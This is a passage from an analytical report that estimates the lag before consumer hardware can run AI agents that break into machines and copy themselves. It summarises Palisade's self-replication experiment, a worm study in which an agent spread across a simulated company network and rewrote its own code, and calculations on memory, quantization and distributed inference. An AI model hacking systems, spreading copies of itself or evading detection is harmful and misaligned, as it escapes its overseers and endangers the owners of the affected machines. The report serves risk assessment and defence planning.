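Models that fit on one card lag further behind, by an amount that depends a good deal on the test. Epoch AI's table accompanying its four-month estimate includes one suitable model, a hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, released on 25 February 2026. It scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, scored 142.0, and o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3. So the small model was about 10 to 12 months behind, roughly twice the strict figure for open-weight models of any size. The uncertainty is large, though. The small model's 90 per cent range runs from about 141 to 151, which extends above GPT-5's score.

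Results on the Artificial Analysis index suggest a shorter lag. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports an April 2026 comparison in which Qwen3.5-27B matched GPT-5 on its medium setting, at most eight months after GPT-5 came out. Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the next small Qwen model came within one point of GLM-5.2 in August. GLM-5.2, which has well over 700 billion weights, was then about two months old, so on that index models that run on a home computer were about two months behind the best large open-weight model.

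Scores from different versions of this index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* gives the new model the same 52 points, on a version that combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives it 20 because the index has since changed. Comparing that 20 with a frontier model's score from August would greatly exaggerate the lag.

For agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, most of the available scores come from Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the small models. Qwen reported that Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, scored 59.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older, had the same score. The small model was nearly four points behind Opus 4.5 on two programming tests, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Qwen later compared Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, with Claude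 Opus 4.6, which was six months older. The small model was eight points ahead on SWE-bench Pro but about five behind on the newer Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Taken at face value, these results put the lag at five or six months, or a little more. The best closed models of mid-2026 were well ahead by then, as these scores from Qwen and Qwen show:

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B (April 2026) | Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | Best of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
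|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5 | 61.7 | 80.0 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 13.3 | 42.2 | 73.0 |

The small models improved most on DeepSWE, another programming test, where their score tripled in under four months, though they remain furthest behind on that test.

Qwen has an interest in the results of its own comparisons, and its figures look inconsistent. Opus 4.6 scored 53.4 on SWE-bench Pro in the August comparison, but the older Opus 4.5 scored 57.1 in the April one. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at programming, so the 3.7-point difference probably comes from how Qwen ran or collected the tests. That difference is about as large as some of the gaps between the small models and the frontier ones.

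The harness can matter even more. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) describes an independent researcher who got Qwen3.6-27B to 90.0 on SWE-bench Verified by running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. Qwen had reported 77.2. Sukhareva argues that small open models can look better than Claude on benchmarks without feeling better to the developers who use them. A fair measurement of the lag would give both models the best harness available. Someone launching a replicating agent could also choose the best harness, so a score from a plain one may overstate how far behind the small model would be in practice.

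Many of these scores also come from models running at full precision, which a home user can't match. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that 4-bit quantization typically lowers a model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by 1 to 3 points. The best score among models that fit on a large laptop rose from 33 to 47 between October 2025 and May 2026, or two points a month. At that rate, quantization adds two to six weeks to the lag.

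No one appears to have published a time horizon for a consumer-sized model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers frontier models, and METR says it may skip some releases because of limited capacity. The lack of a figure for consumer-sized models is a serious gap in the evidence, since a time horizon would be a much better guide to replication than a test of scientific knowledge.

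### How much benchmark tuning hides

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training on similar tasks, or on the test questions themselves if those have leaked into the training data. Public benchmarks are more vulnerable to this than private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. An independent analysis in 2026 compared results on nine public and eight private benchmarks to estimate how much such training makes open-weight models look better than they are. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

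The researchers set score levels on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to reach each level and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 reached them in January 2025, an interval of 4.3 months. They collected about 110 such intervals.

There are several reasons to doubt the size of the difference:

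- People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host open-weight models, because they don't want to send their questions to the developer. A faulty installation at one of those companies would lower the scores and lengthen the apparent lag.
- Some of the private benchmarks are not completely private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, which could have helped the closed side.
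- The private benchmarks also test different things. All three of the reasoning benchmarks are private, so some of the difference may come from the subject and not from tuning.
- Few benchmarks include every important model. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the first judgment about which intervals were still usable, and the researchers overruled it in some cases.

The first two would make the true difference smaller. The researchers nevertheless suspect that the lag on real work is longer than the lag on even the private benchmarks, because developers train on benchmark-like tasks in general and the large companies have more data from real customers. They describe this as speculation.

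Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison for consumer-sized models. If the same ratio applied to them, the 6.3 to 7.4 months that Epoch AI found on its three test-based measures would become about 11 to 13 months. That is close to Epoch AI's result on LM Arena, which has no fixed questions to learn, though this could be a coincidence.

The analysis also measures a past lag, the age of the frontier results that open-weight models have just matched, whereas the warning window depends on how long today's frontier results will go unmatched. The two are equal only if the lag is steady, and researchers disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking. This analysis found that it had grown since January 2025, while AISI found that on cyber tasks it had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat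 the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Longer forecasts

Some people expect the spread to consumer devices to take much longer. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months, in late 2027, and called this conservative. He relied on a finding that the number of weights needed for a given level of ability halves every three and a half months. Going from 744 billion weights to 40 billion takes a little over four halvings, or about 15 months. But the finding comes from testing 51 models not yet trained as assistants or agents on five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

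Osman didn't say how he would judge whether a model was as good as GLM-5.2. By August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B had nearly matched GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. But in Anthropic's October experiment, small models still struggled to complete a sequence that GLM-5.2 could.

Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* considers ordinary laptops, which usually have less memory available for a model than an RTX 5090. He assumes that models keep improving, open-weight models stay about four months behind on benchmarks, and laptops don't improve at all. His dates are for equal benchmark scores, and he guesses that equal performance in real use will come 6 to 12 months later. Both forecasts are informed opinions, and they start from larger or newer models than those consumer hardware has already matched.

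### A figure for replication

For replication on home computers, 6 to 12 months still looks like the best range. The agentic scores of small models and the cyber results of larger ones support the short end, while the Capabilities Index and the private benchmarks fit the long end. The lag could plausibly exceed 12 months if replication depends mainly on long unsupervised work, or fall below 6 if being small turns out to be a large advantage. People preparing defences should plan on 6 months, since being ready too early does less harm than being ready too late. A lag nearer 12 months is a more sensible best guess for when a home computer will actually run an agent that can replicate.

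| Lag | What the researchers measured | Model size | Date | Probable error for replication on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 6 to 12 months | Question answering and user preference | Up to 40 billion weights | Data to August 2025 | Too short, because of benchmark tuning and the lack of long tasks |
| 10 to 12 months, from scores published by Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | 35 billion | February 2026 | Unclear, because it rests on one model with an uncertain score |
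| About 5 months, from scores published by Qwen | Command-line tasks | 27 billion | April 2026 | Too short, because it is the developer's own result and the closest match of several |
| Epoch AI: 4 months, or 6 on the strict test | Many benchmarks combined | Any | January to May 2026 | Too short, because of model size and benchmark tuning |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks: 8 to 10 months | Private benchmarks | Any | 2026 | Too short for model size, but hosting faults may have lengthened it |
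| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*: 5.7 months | Length of cyber tasks | Any | 2026 | Too short, because of model size |
| AISI: 4 to 7 months | Short cyber tasks and long simulated attacks | Any | July 2026 | Too short, because of model size and the absence of active defenders |
| Epoch AI: 6 to 7 months | Cyber tasks combined | Any | October 2026 | Too short, because of model size |

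## Testing consumer-sized models on replication itself

The range of 6 to 12 months comes from tests of other skills. Palisade's May 2026 experiment allows a more direct estimate because consumer-sized models and frontier models of known age attempted the same task of breaking into a machine and setting up a copy there. In its data, the small models were two, five or eleven months behind, depending on the success rate required, and at high success rates they had not caught up at all.

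### What Palisade did

In each run described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent on one machine received a single prompt to gain control of a second machine and install a working model and harness there, then worked without help. The researchers had built the second machine's website with one deliberate, easy flaw and no defences. They told the agent which machine to attack but not what the flaw was. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests at the end. The copy did not have to survive for any length of time or escape notice.

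Palisade tested six closed models and three consumer-sized Qwen models. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The last column shows 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the counts by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| Model | Released | Runs | Broke in | Working copy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) | 2–18% |
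| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 45 | 0 (0%) | 0–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) | 8–31% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 77 | 0 (0%) | 0–4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) | 65–90% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 34 | 12 (33%) | 20–50% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | 25 | 9 | 0 (0%) | 0–13% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | By early May 2026 | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) | 5–29% |
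| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) | 22–47% |

Palisade also tested an older Qwen model with 122 billion weights, which succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19 per cent). The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better, so a newer generation may matter more than size here, although the intervals for the two success rates overlap.

The chain of four machines, in which each copy of Qwen3.6-27B made the next, took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This single demonstration doesn't show how often such a chain would work. If each of the three steps succeeded a third of the time, independently of the others, about one chain in 27 would reach the fourth machine.

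### The lag at different success rates

The table gives the lag at several required success rates, counted between the models' release dates.

| Required success rate | First frontier model | Consumer-sized model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Qwen3.6-27B, April 2026 | About 11 months |
| 15% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Qwen3.6-27B, April 2026 | About 5 months |
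| 33% | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| 50% or 80% | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None by 7 May 2026 | More than 2 months |

Qwen3.6-27B had the same 33 per cent success rate as GPT-5.4, which was only a month older. But Opus 4.6 had already passed that rate in February, so the lag at that level is two months.

The lag gets shorter as the required rate rises to 33 per cent because the frontier moved unevenly. Anthropic's models went from 6 to 16 per cent in six months and then to 81 per cent in another three, so a single release took them past every rate in between. Qwen3.6-27B reached 33 per cent two months after that release, but Opus 4.6 was still more than twice as reliable.

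Some of these lags depend on a single run. With one fewer success, Opus 4.5 would have scored 14 per cent, Opus 4.6 would have been the first to reach the 15 per cent mark, and the lag there would be two months instead of five. Qwen3.6-27B would have missed the 33 per cent mark with one fewer success. The confidence intervals for Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B overlap, so the two models could have the same true success rate. In that case, the lag at Qwen3.6-27B's level would be five months.

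The result at 50 per cent is firmer, because Opus 4.6's interval lies entirely above that rate and Qwen3.6-27B's lies entirely below it. The threshold proposed earlier also uses a 50 per cent success rate, but for a far harder task than Palisade's. On Palisade's task, the window opened in February 2026 and was still open when the paper appeared in May. Qwen3.8-27B came out in August. If it can succeed half the time, the lag at that rate was at most six months, but nobody seems to have published a result for it.

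### Was the comparison fair?

Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of ability, but the models refused at very different rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 11 of 59. If refusals counted as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate would drop to 15 per cent and Qwen3.6-27B's only to 27 per cent. The small model would then look well ahead, mainly because it refused less often. But excluding refusals assumes that a model would have done about as well in the runs it refused as in the others.

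More seriously, the models didn't all install the same thing. The closed models have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install the Qwen model with 122 billion weights, a file of about 119 GB that needs two data-centre cards. The small Qwen models installed copies of themselves, which are much smaller files and need only one card.

The counts for each stage suggest that this helped the small models a good deal. After breaking in, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of 28 runs (57 per cent), compared with 12 of 34 (35 per cent) for GPT-5.4 and 6 of 37 (16 per cent) for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 started a copy in 26 runs, but the copy answered requests in only six. Opus 4.5 might well have scored higher with a smaller model to install, and the lag at 33 per cent would then have been about five months.

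The small models were much further behind at breaking in. Opus 4 broke in on all 36 of its runs, whereas Qwen3.6-27B, released 11 months later, did so on 58 per cent and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 81 per cent. If the requirement were breaking in nine times out of ten, the lag would already be more than 11 months.

The harnesses also differed. Each closed model did the whole task as a single agent in a plain harness that Palisade wrote. The Qwen models used ready-made coding harnesses and split the work, with a second agent taking over after the break-in so that neither filled its context window. The small models probably needed this help, but it makes it hard to separate a model's ability from the quality of its harness.

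All the rates in the comparison also come from one website with one flaw. The confidence intervals cover random variation between runs on that website, but not the chance that another target would produce a different ranking. The target does seem to matter, since the 122-billion-weight model's success rate fell from 19 per cent to 9 and 6 per cent when its copies went on to attack the second and third targets.

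Most of these problems make the lag look too short, but a few make it look too long. Palisade tested no small models from other developers and left out Qwen3.5-27B, so an untested small model could have reached some of these rates earlier. Palisade also didn't train any model for the task or tune the harnesses to it.

The small models ran on an A100, a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory, rather than on consumer hardware, and every machine in the four-machine chain had a card of that size. Palisade infers from the number of weights that the result is within reach of home computers. That number is below the limit of 40 billion that Epoch AI gives for the RTX 5090, so the inference is reasonable, but a home user would have to quantize the model and would have less room for text. According to Palisade, the Qwen runs that failed after the second agent took over typically failed because the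 agent ran out of room for text or a transfer timed out. Agents would probably run out of room more often on a 32 GB card like the RTX 5090.

Anthropic's October experiment, in which small models struggled with the full sequence, suggests a longer lag than two months. Zhou and Freeman forecast in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, assuming progress continues at its past rate. They call this a rough estimate, according to *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026). GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the small models would be about six months behind a large open-weight model and presumably further behind the frontier.

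The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Palisade counted one working copy as a success, while the full sequence in Anthropic's test covered eight devices. The small models may also have been weaker. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* names two: Qwen3.5-9B, which is a third the size of Qwen3.6-27B, and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which uses only about 4 billion of its weights at a time.

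### A week on a simulated company network

Palisade's ordinary runs ended once one copy worked. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), the worm study whose success rates at each stage appeared earlier, gave an agent a week to spread. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that resembled a company's, with servers, workstations and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defences.

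The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average the agent identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and put running copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8 per cent of the network. Some runs reached seven generations of copies. The agent occasionally rewrote its own code, so the researchers checked the machines directly as well as its logs.

Most of these copies did not include a model. Only 5 of the 33 machines represented computers with a suitable GPU, and copies on the other 28 had to send their questions to a model running elsewhere. Even the five had no real GPU in the main experiment, because the team ran the model for every copy on a shared pool of 30 GPUs. The 61.8 per cent figure therefore counts copies of the agent's software. Copying the software alone does not meet the threshold proposed earlier, which also requires a working copy of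 the model.

Guan and colleagues tested installation separately, on machines with real GPUs to which the agent already had full access. The agent installed both the model and its own software in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 51 to 82 per cent). When it did not have to install the model, it succeeded in 30 of 32.

This study also used non-consumer hardware, a pool of ten A100s and twenty RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell workstation cards. The workstation cards each have 96 GB of memory, three times as much as an RTX 5090. The team describes the model only as an open-weight model from 2025, quantized to fit on one 80 GB card. At 4 bits per weight, such a card can hold a model with well over 100 billion weights, so a "single-GPU" model in this study could be far too large for a gaming computer.

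The agent was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network. Going from one machine to 16 or 17 takes about four doublings, so each took 30 hours on average. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours in a simulator published by Palisade, which works out to a doubling every 53 minutes. But the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as easy as those in Palisade's laboratory, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for a replicator running on cheap household devices.

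### How much a harness can make up for

Earlier evaluators had mostly dismissed models of this size as too weak for such a task. Guan and colleagues argue that those evaluators confused what a model knows with how well it makes decisions. Large models remember more about particular programs and their faults. A small model may correctly work out what is wrong with a machine and still fail because it can't recall some technical detail. The team's harness supplied such details when they became relevant, recorded what the agent had found, and handled routine operations. The researchers did not train the model further.

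Three of the machines provide some evidence that looking up a flaw can adequately substitute for remembering it. Their flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised them. When the agent was given public documents about the flaws during the run, it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 per cent).

About two-thirds of the failed break-ins happened because the agent made errors in carrying out a suitable approach. The harness also did much of the copying. The agent kept making mistakes when copying itself until the researchers gave it dedicated tools, with which it succeeded on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. Part of the measured ability therefore comes from those tools.

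The team presents its explanation as a hypothesis. A direct test would run a small model and a frontier model on the same machines, each with a plain harness and with the full one. If a harness mainly supplies missing knowledge, it should help the small model more, because the frontier model already has much of that knowledge. Suppose the full harness raises the frontier model from 60 to 70 per cent and the small model from 20 to 60. The gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 10, and a lag measured with plain harnesses would be too long.

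A little extra training can have a similar effect. Guan and colleagues cite work by Boyi Wei and others, who improved a model with 32 billion weights by more than 40 per cent on hacking tasks, using eight hours of computing on one data-centre GPU.

This makes the end of the warning window harder to date. The model in the Toronto study was already public in 2025, and only the software around it, called a harness, changed in 2026. Building such a harness takes skill, and Guan and colleagues have withheld theirs from the public. The lag could therefore be several months shorter for an expert team than for someone who relies on ready-made tools. Palisade's small models are the better guide to the lag for people using ready-made tools, because they ran in a general-purpose harness that anyone can download.

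### What outside experts said

Experts who commented on Palisade's study mostly accepted the result but questioned its importance. O'Reilly thought it was probably the first time a model had broken into a server to copy itself there, but pointed out, as Futurism reports, that malware has been copying itself for decades. Michał Woźniak, another independent expert, found the study interesting but saw no reason for serious concern for now, according to the Croatian newspaper Večernji list's *AI se prvi put uspio sam kopirati na druga računala u testu*. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the system "a worm with a planner attached". He thought the new development was how quickly the success rates had risen.

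Palisade largely concedes that its targets were easy. It says real systems have defences its targets lacked and rarely expose login details the way its targets did. Guan and colleagues likewise call the density of vulnerable machines on their network artificial, and they describe its layout, in which every machine could reach every other, as a worst case. They say they wanted to test whether an agent can use reasoning to break into varied machines, which they consider a different problem from finding the few weak ones on a well-maintained network.

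That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it limits what we can infer from the 61.8 per cent figure about real-world spread. At the worm's overall success rate of about 37 per cent per attempt, each copy needs roughly three attempts to replace itself. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the agent couldn't tell which, each copy would need about 27 attempts.

There is more disagreement about whether anyone would notice. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, agreed with O'Reilly that model size is a practical obstacle, and told Live Science that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present. Palisade replies in its paper that large model transfers are routine wherever people run AI servers, and that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The ten-day figure is a weak answer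 to O'Reilly because it covers all intrusions, and he argues that this kind is unusually conspicuous. The Toronto agent left consistent traces that monitoring could detect, though partly because the researchers had deliberately given it no means of hiding.

Palisade itself raises what may be the strongest objection, that few machines on the internet have a GPU able to run the model. It expects that finding reachable, vulnerable ones would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but it did not test that step. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most with enough memory for their model, but how many an agent could reach is unknown. Their design needs fewer GPUs because one machine with a GPU can run the model for many machines without one. This makes the spread easier to start but also easier to stop, since shutting down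 the few machines with GPUs would leave the remaining copies without a model to run on.

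## Checking what scattered consumer hardware can run

Palisade's small models ran on data-centre cards, so their success doesn't show whether a home computer could host the same agent. Based on the arithmetic, one good gaming card probably could, and at a useful speed, but with little memory left for the text the agent is working on. A much larger model split between several home computers would be too slow for most of what an agent does. One card's memory is therefore a sensible limit on model size when estimating the end of the warning window.

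### Fitting the model into memory

A model's weights take up

memory in GB = weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | RTX 5090s needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights (Qwen3.6-27B) | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| 35 billion (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 2 |
| 744 billion (GLM-5.2) | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB | 12 |

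The table counts only the weights. In practice a 4-bit file is a little larger, because quantization leaves some numbers at higher precision. At Epoch AI's average of 0.54 bytes per weight, the 27-billion-parameter model takes 14.6 GB and GLM-5.2 about 402 GB. With 2 GiB per card reserved for other software, GLM-5.2 needs 14 cards for its weights alone, and processing text takes additional memory.

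The memory left after loading the model limits the agent's context, the text it is working on. The model stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. At Epoch AI's rate of 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens, an RTX 5090 running the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has room for about 17,000 tokens. That isn't much for an agent that reads error messages, documentation and its own notes. A 24 GB card, such as the older RTX 4090, has room for about 8,000 tokens, and a 16 GB card can't hold the model.

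The allowance is too generous for some models, though. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, ran Gemma3-27B on one RTX 5090 with four requests of 8,000 tokens each. At Epoch AI's rate, that much text would need 26 GiB of memory, which would not have fitted beside the weights. So 17,000 tokens is a cautious figure, and the real limit depends on how the model stores its context. Knoop and Holtmann could not run the same model at 16 bits on any of their machines, including one with two RTX 5090s.

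### What quantization does to an agent

An agent on a home computer will almost certainly run at about 4 bits per weight. At 8 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model would fit on an RTX 5090 but leave room for only about 3,000 tokens of context at Epoch AI's rate of memory per token.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on how much reducing the precision of a model's weights harms its performance, because it tested two of the small models that Palisade used. The agents in the study used software tools to serve simulated customers of a telecoms company and a shop. Qwen3.6-27B completed 96.3 per cent of the telecoms tasks at 16 bits and 96.9 per cent at 4 bits, and its rate of calls to tools that don't exist stayed below half a per cent. Reducing the weights to 8 bits caused almost no loss of performance in any model.

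Gemma-4-31B fared worse at 4 bits. The share of its calls that went to non-existent tools rose from 19.5 to 38.3 per cent, although its score fell only from 66.7 to 65.4. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, so the agent had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores allowing only two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. They found that quantization made the model's existing kinds of error more frequent and added almost no new kinds, and Qwen3.6-27B had made few errors before quantization.

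Since failures can give a replicating agent away, a benchmark that forgives ten of them will understate the cost of quantization.

Quantization can also change how an agent reaches the same score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 115 competition problems, three times each, and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits. But before quantization, the smallest model solved 17 problems without testing its code and 10 after testing it. At 4 bits, it solved none without testing and 25 after. The extra testing uses up time and context, which are both scarce on a home computer. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 13.9 per cent to about 11. That could be chance, but if the drop is real, the model lost about a fifth of its successes.

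The least favourable figures come from *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025), a comparison across twelve agentic tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises its results, reporting that 4-bit models lost 1 to 3 per cent on planning workflows and using tools, but 10 to 15 per cent on real-world applications. The comparison predates the models that matter here.

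Going below 4 bits looks unpromising as a way to fit a bigger model on the card. GLM-5.2 would still need six cards at 2 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, found that precision made little difference to an already weak model until 2 bits, where it lost what ability it had. In the same study, a single chance to repair a malformed step raised one small model's pass rate from 45 to 57 per cent at 8 bits, a bigger effect than many of the losses above. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) found that agents were not consistently worse at recovering from a tool failure at 4 bits than at 8.

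None of these studies tested replication. For Qwen3.6-27B, at least, quantization looks like a smaller obstacle than the shortage of room for context.

### Long tasks in a small memory

An agent that runs out of room for its history has to discard or summarise part of it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested the effect of this on tasks of between 2 and 32 dependent steps, comparing agents that kept their whole history with agents whose history had been compressed. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 per cent with the full history and by about 50 per cent with the compressed one. If both kinds of agent had a 90 per cent chance of completing two steps, their chance of completing 32 would be about 61 per cent with the full history and about 36 per cent with the compressed one.

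Padding the history with extra text did not make the decline steeper, so the decline came mainly from having to get many steps right in a row. Crude compression made it worse.

Better compression methods may avoid most of this. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, trained an agent to branch off for each subtask and keep only a short summary when it finished. On long research and programming tasks, the agent matched or beat ordinary agents while using a tenth of the active context. That would let an RTX 5090 handle a 170,000-token job. The agent needed special training, but anyone can train an open-weight model. Palisade's small models already did something cruder by handing over to a second agent after the break-in.

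Consumer hardware would run out of memory long before an agent's history grew long enough for open-weight models to fail altogether. On *AgentLongBench* (2026), a test of agents with very long histories, open-weight models start with lower scores than the best closed models, and their scores become negligible by a million tokens. At Epoch AI's rate, a million tokens would need over 700 GiB of memory.

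### Speed on one card

To produce each token, the card has to read every weight that the model uses. For a single stream of text this takes longer than the calculations do, so memory bandwidth (how fast the card can read its own memory) sets the limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model quantized to 38 GB. An Apple M4 Max chip reads 400 GB per second, and dividing that by the model's size gives a ceiling of 10 or 11 tokens per second. The same calculation gives ceilings for the models that fit on one card. The bandwidth of the RTX 5090 comes from Knoop and Holtmann, and the bandwidths of the RTX 3090 and the H100, a data-centre card, come from *AgentPerfBench* (2026).

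| Hardware | Bandwidth | Ceiling, 27 billion weights, all used | Ceiling, 35 billion weights, 3 billion used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Max | 400 GB/s | 27 tokens/s | 247 tokens/s |
| RTX 3090 | 936 GB/s | 64 tokens/s | 578 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 | 1,800 GB/s | 123 tokens/s | 1,111 tokens/s |
| H100 | 3,352 GB/s | 230 tokens/s | 2,069 tokens/s |

The last column is for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion, so the card reads 1.6 GB per token instead of 19 and generates text faster. The model still needs enough memory for all 35 billion, because the next token may use different ones. The design may also make the model somewhat less capable, since this model produced working copies less often in Palisade's test than the slower Qwen3.6-27B did.

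Real speeds are well below these ceilings. Knoop and Holtmann's energy measurements imply that Gemma3-27B produced about 98 tokens per second in total across four concurrent requests on an RTX 5090, or about 25 per request. The card first had to process an 8,000-token prompt for each request, so a single agent that kept its context in memory would be faster. GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, reached 319 to 424 tokens per second in total at the same context length but only 100 at 32,000 tokens. Long contexts slow the card down because it has to read the stored context as well as the weights.

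Fifty tokens per second seems a reasonable working estimate for one agent running a 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090. At that speed, the agent writes a 20,000-token answer in under seven minutes.

### Splitting a large model between homes

A group of home computers could in principle run GLM-5.2 by splitting its layers among them, with each machine doing its share of the calculation and passing the result to the next. A language model can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one, so every token has to travel through all the machines in turn. GLM-5.2 would need 14 machines with one RTX 5090 each. If each transfer takes 50 milliseconds, the network alone adds 0.7 seconds per token. One stream then gets at most about 1.4 tokens per second, and less once the machines' own calculation time is included.

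Experiments give similar speeds. Petals, a system that pools volunteers' GPUs over the internet, ran a 176-billion-parameter model at about one step per second, according to *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026). *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used Petals to split a 30-billion-parameter model across RTX 5090s in three US states. Network transfers took 57.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.1 in a data centre, and made up more than half of the running time.

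They break down the time for one transfer like this:

transfer time = delay + (number of streams × data per token) ÷ bandwidth

For their model, the data come to about 13 KB per stream. A home connection of 20 megabits per second sends that in 5 milliseconds, so for one stream the delay matters far more than the bandwidth. Batching helps because streams processed together share the same delay. On a network slowed to 20 megabits per second, the team's system, BloomBee, produced 67 tokens per second with a batch of 32 streams, but only about two per second for each stream.

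So batching recovers total output, which helps someone with many independent jobs, but it doesn't speed up a single agent that has to see the result of each step before choosing the next. At 2.5 tokens per second, the 20,000-token answer takes more than two hours.

Speculative decoding can recover some of the speed of a single stream. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If three tokens per pass turned out right, the limit of 2.5 would rise to about 7.5, before counting the time for the extra work. The guesses also add data to each transfer. The added data are small for one stream, but with large batches on slow connections they can take more time to send than the technique saves, so BloomBee turns it off in those conditions.

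Some developers are more hopeful about pooled GPUs. *Parallax* (2025) concludes that they can provide a practical service if the software places the parts of the model carefully, but it compares them with other decentralised systems. *DeServe* (2025) made the comparison with a data centre and found that spreading a model across the United States cut total output by 58 per cent. Home computers are also unreliable. If each of 14 machines is switched on and connected 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 14 are available only 23 per cent of the time. Spare machines would help, but they would increase the number the agent needs.

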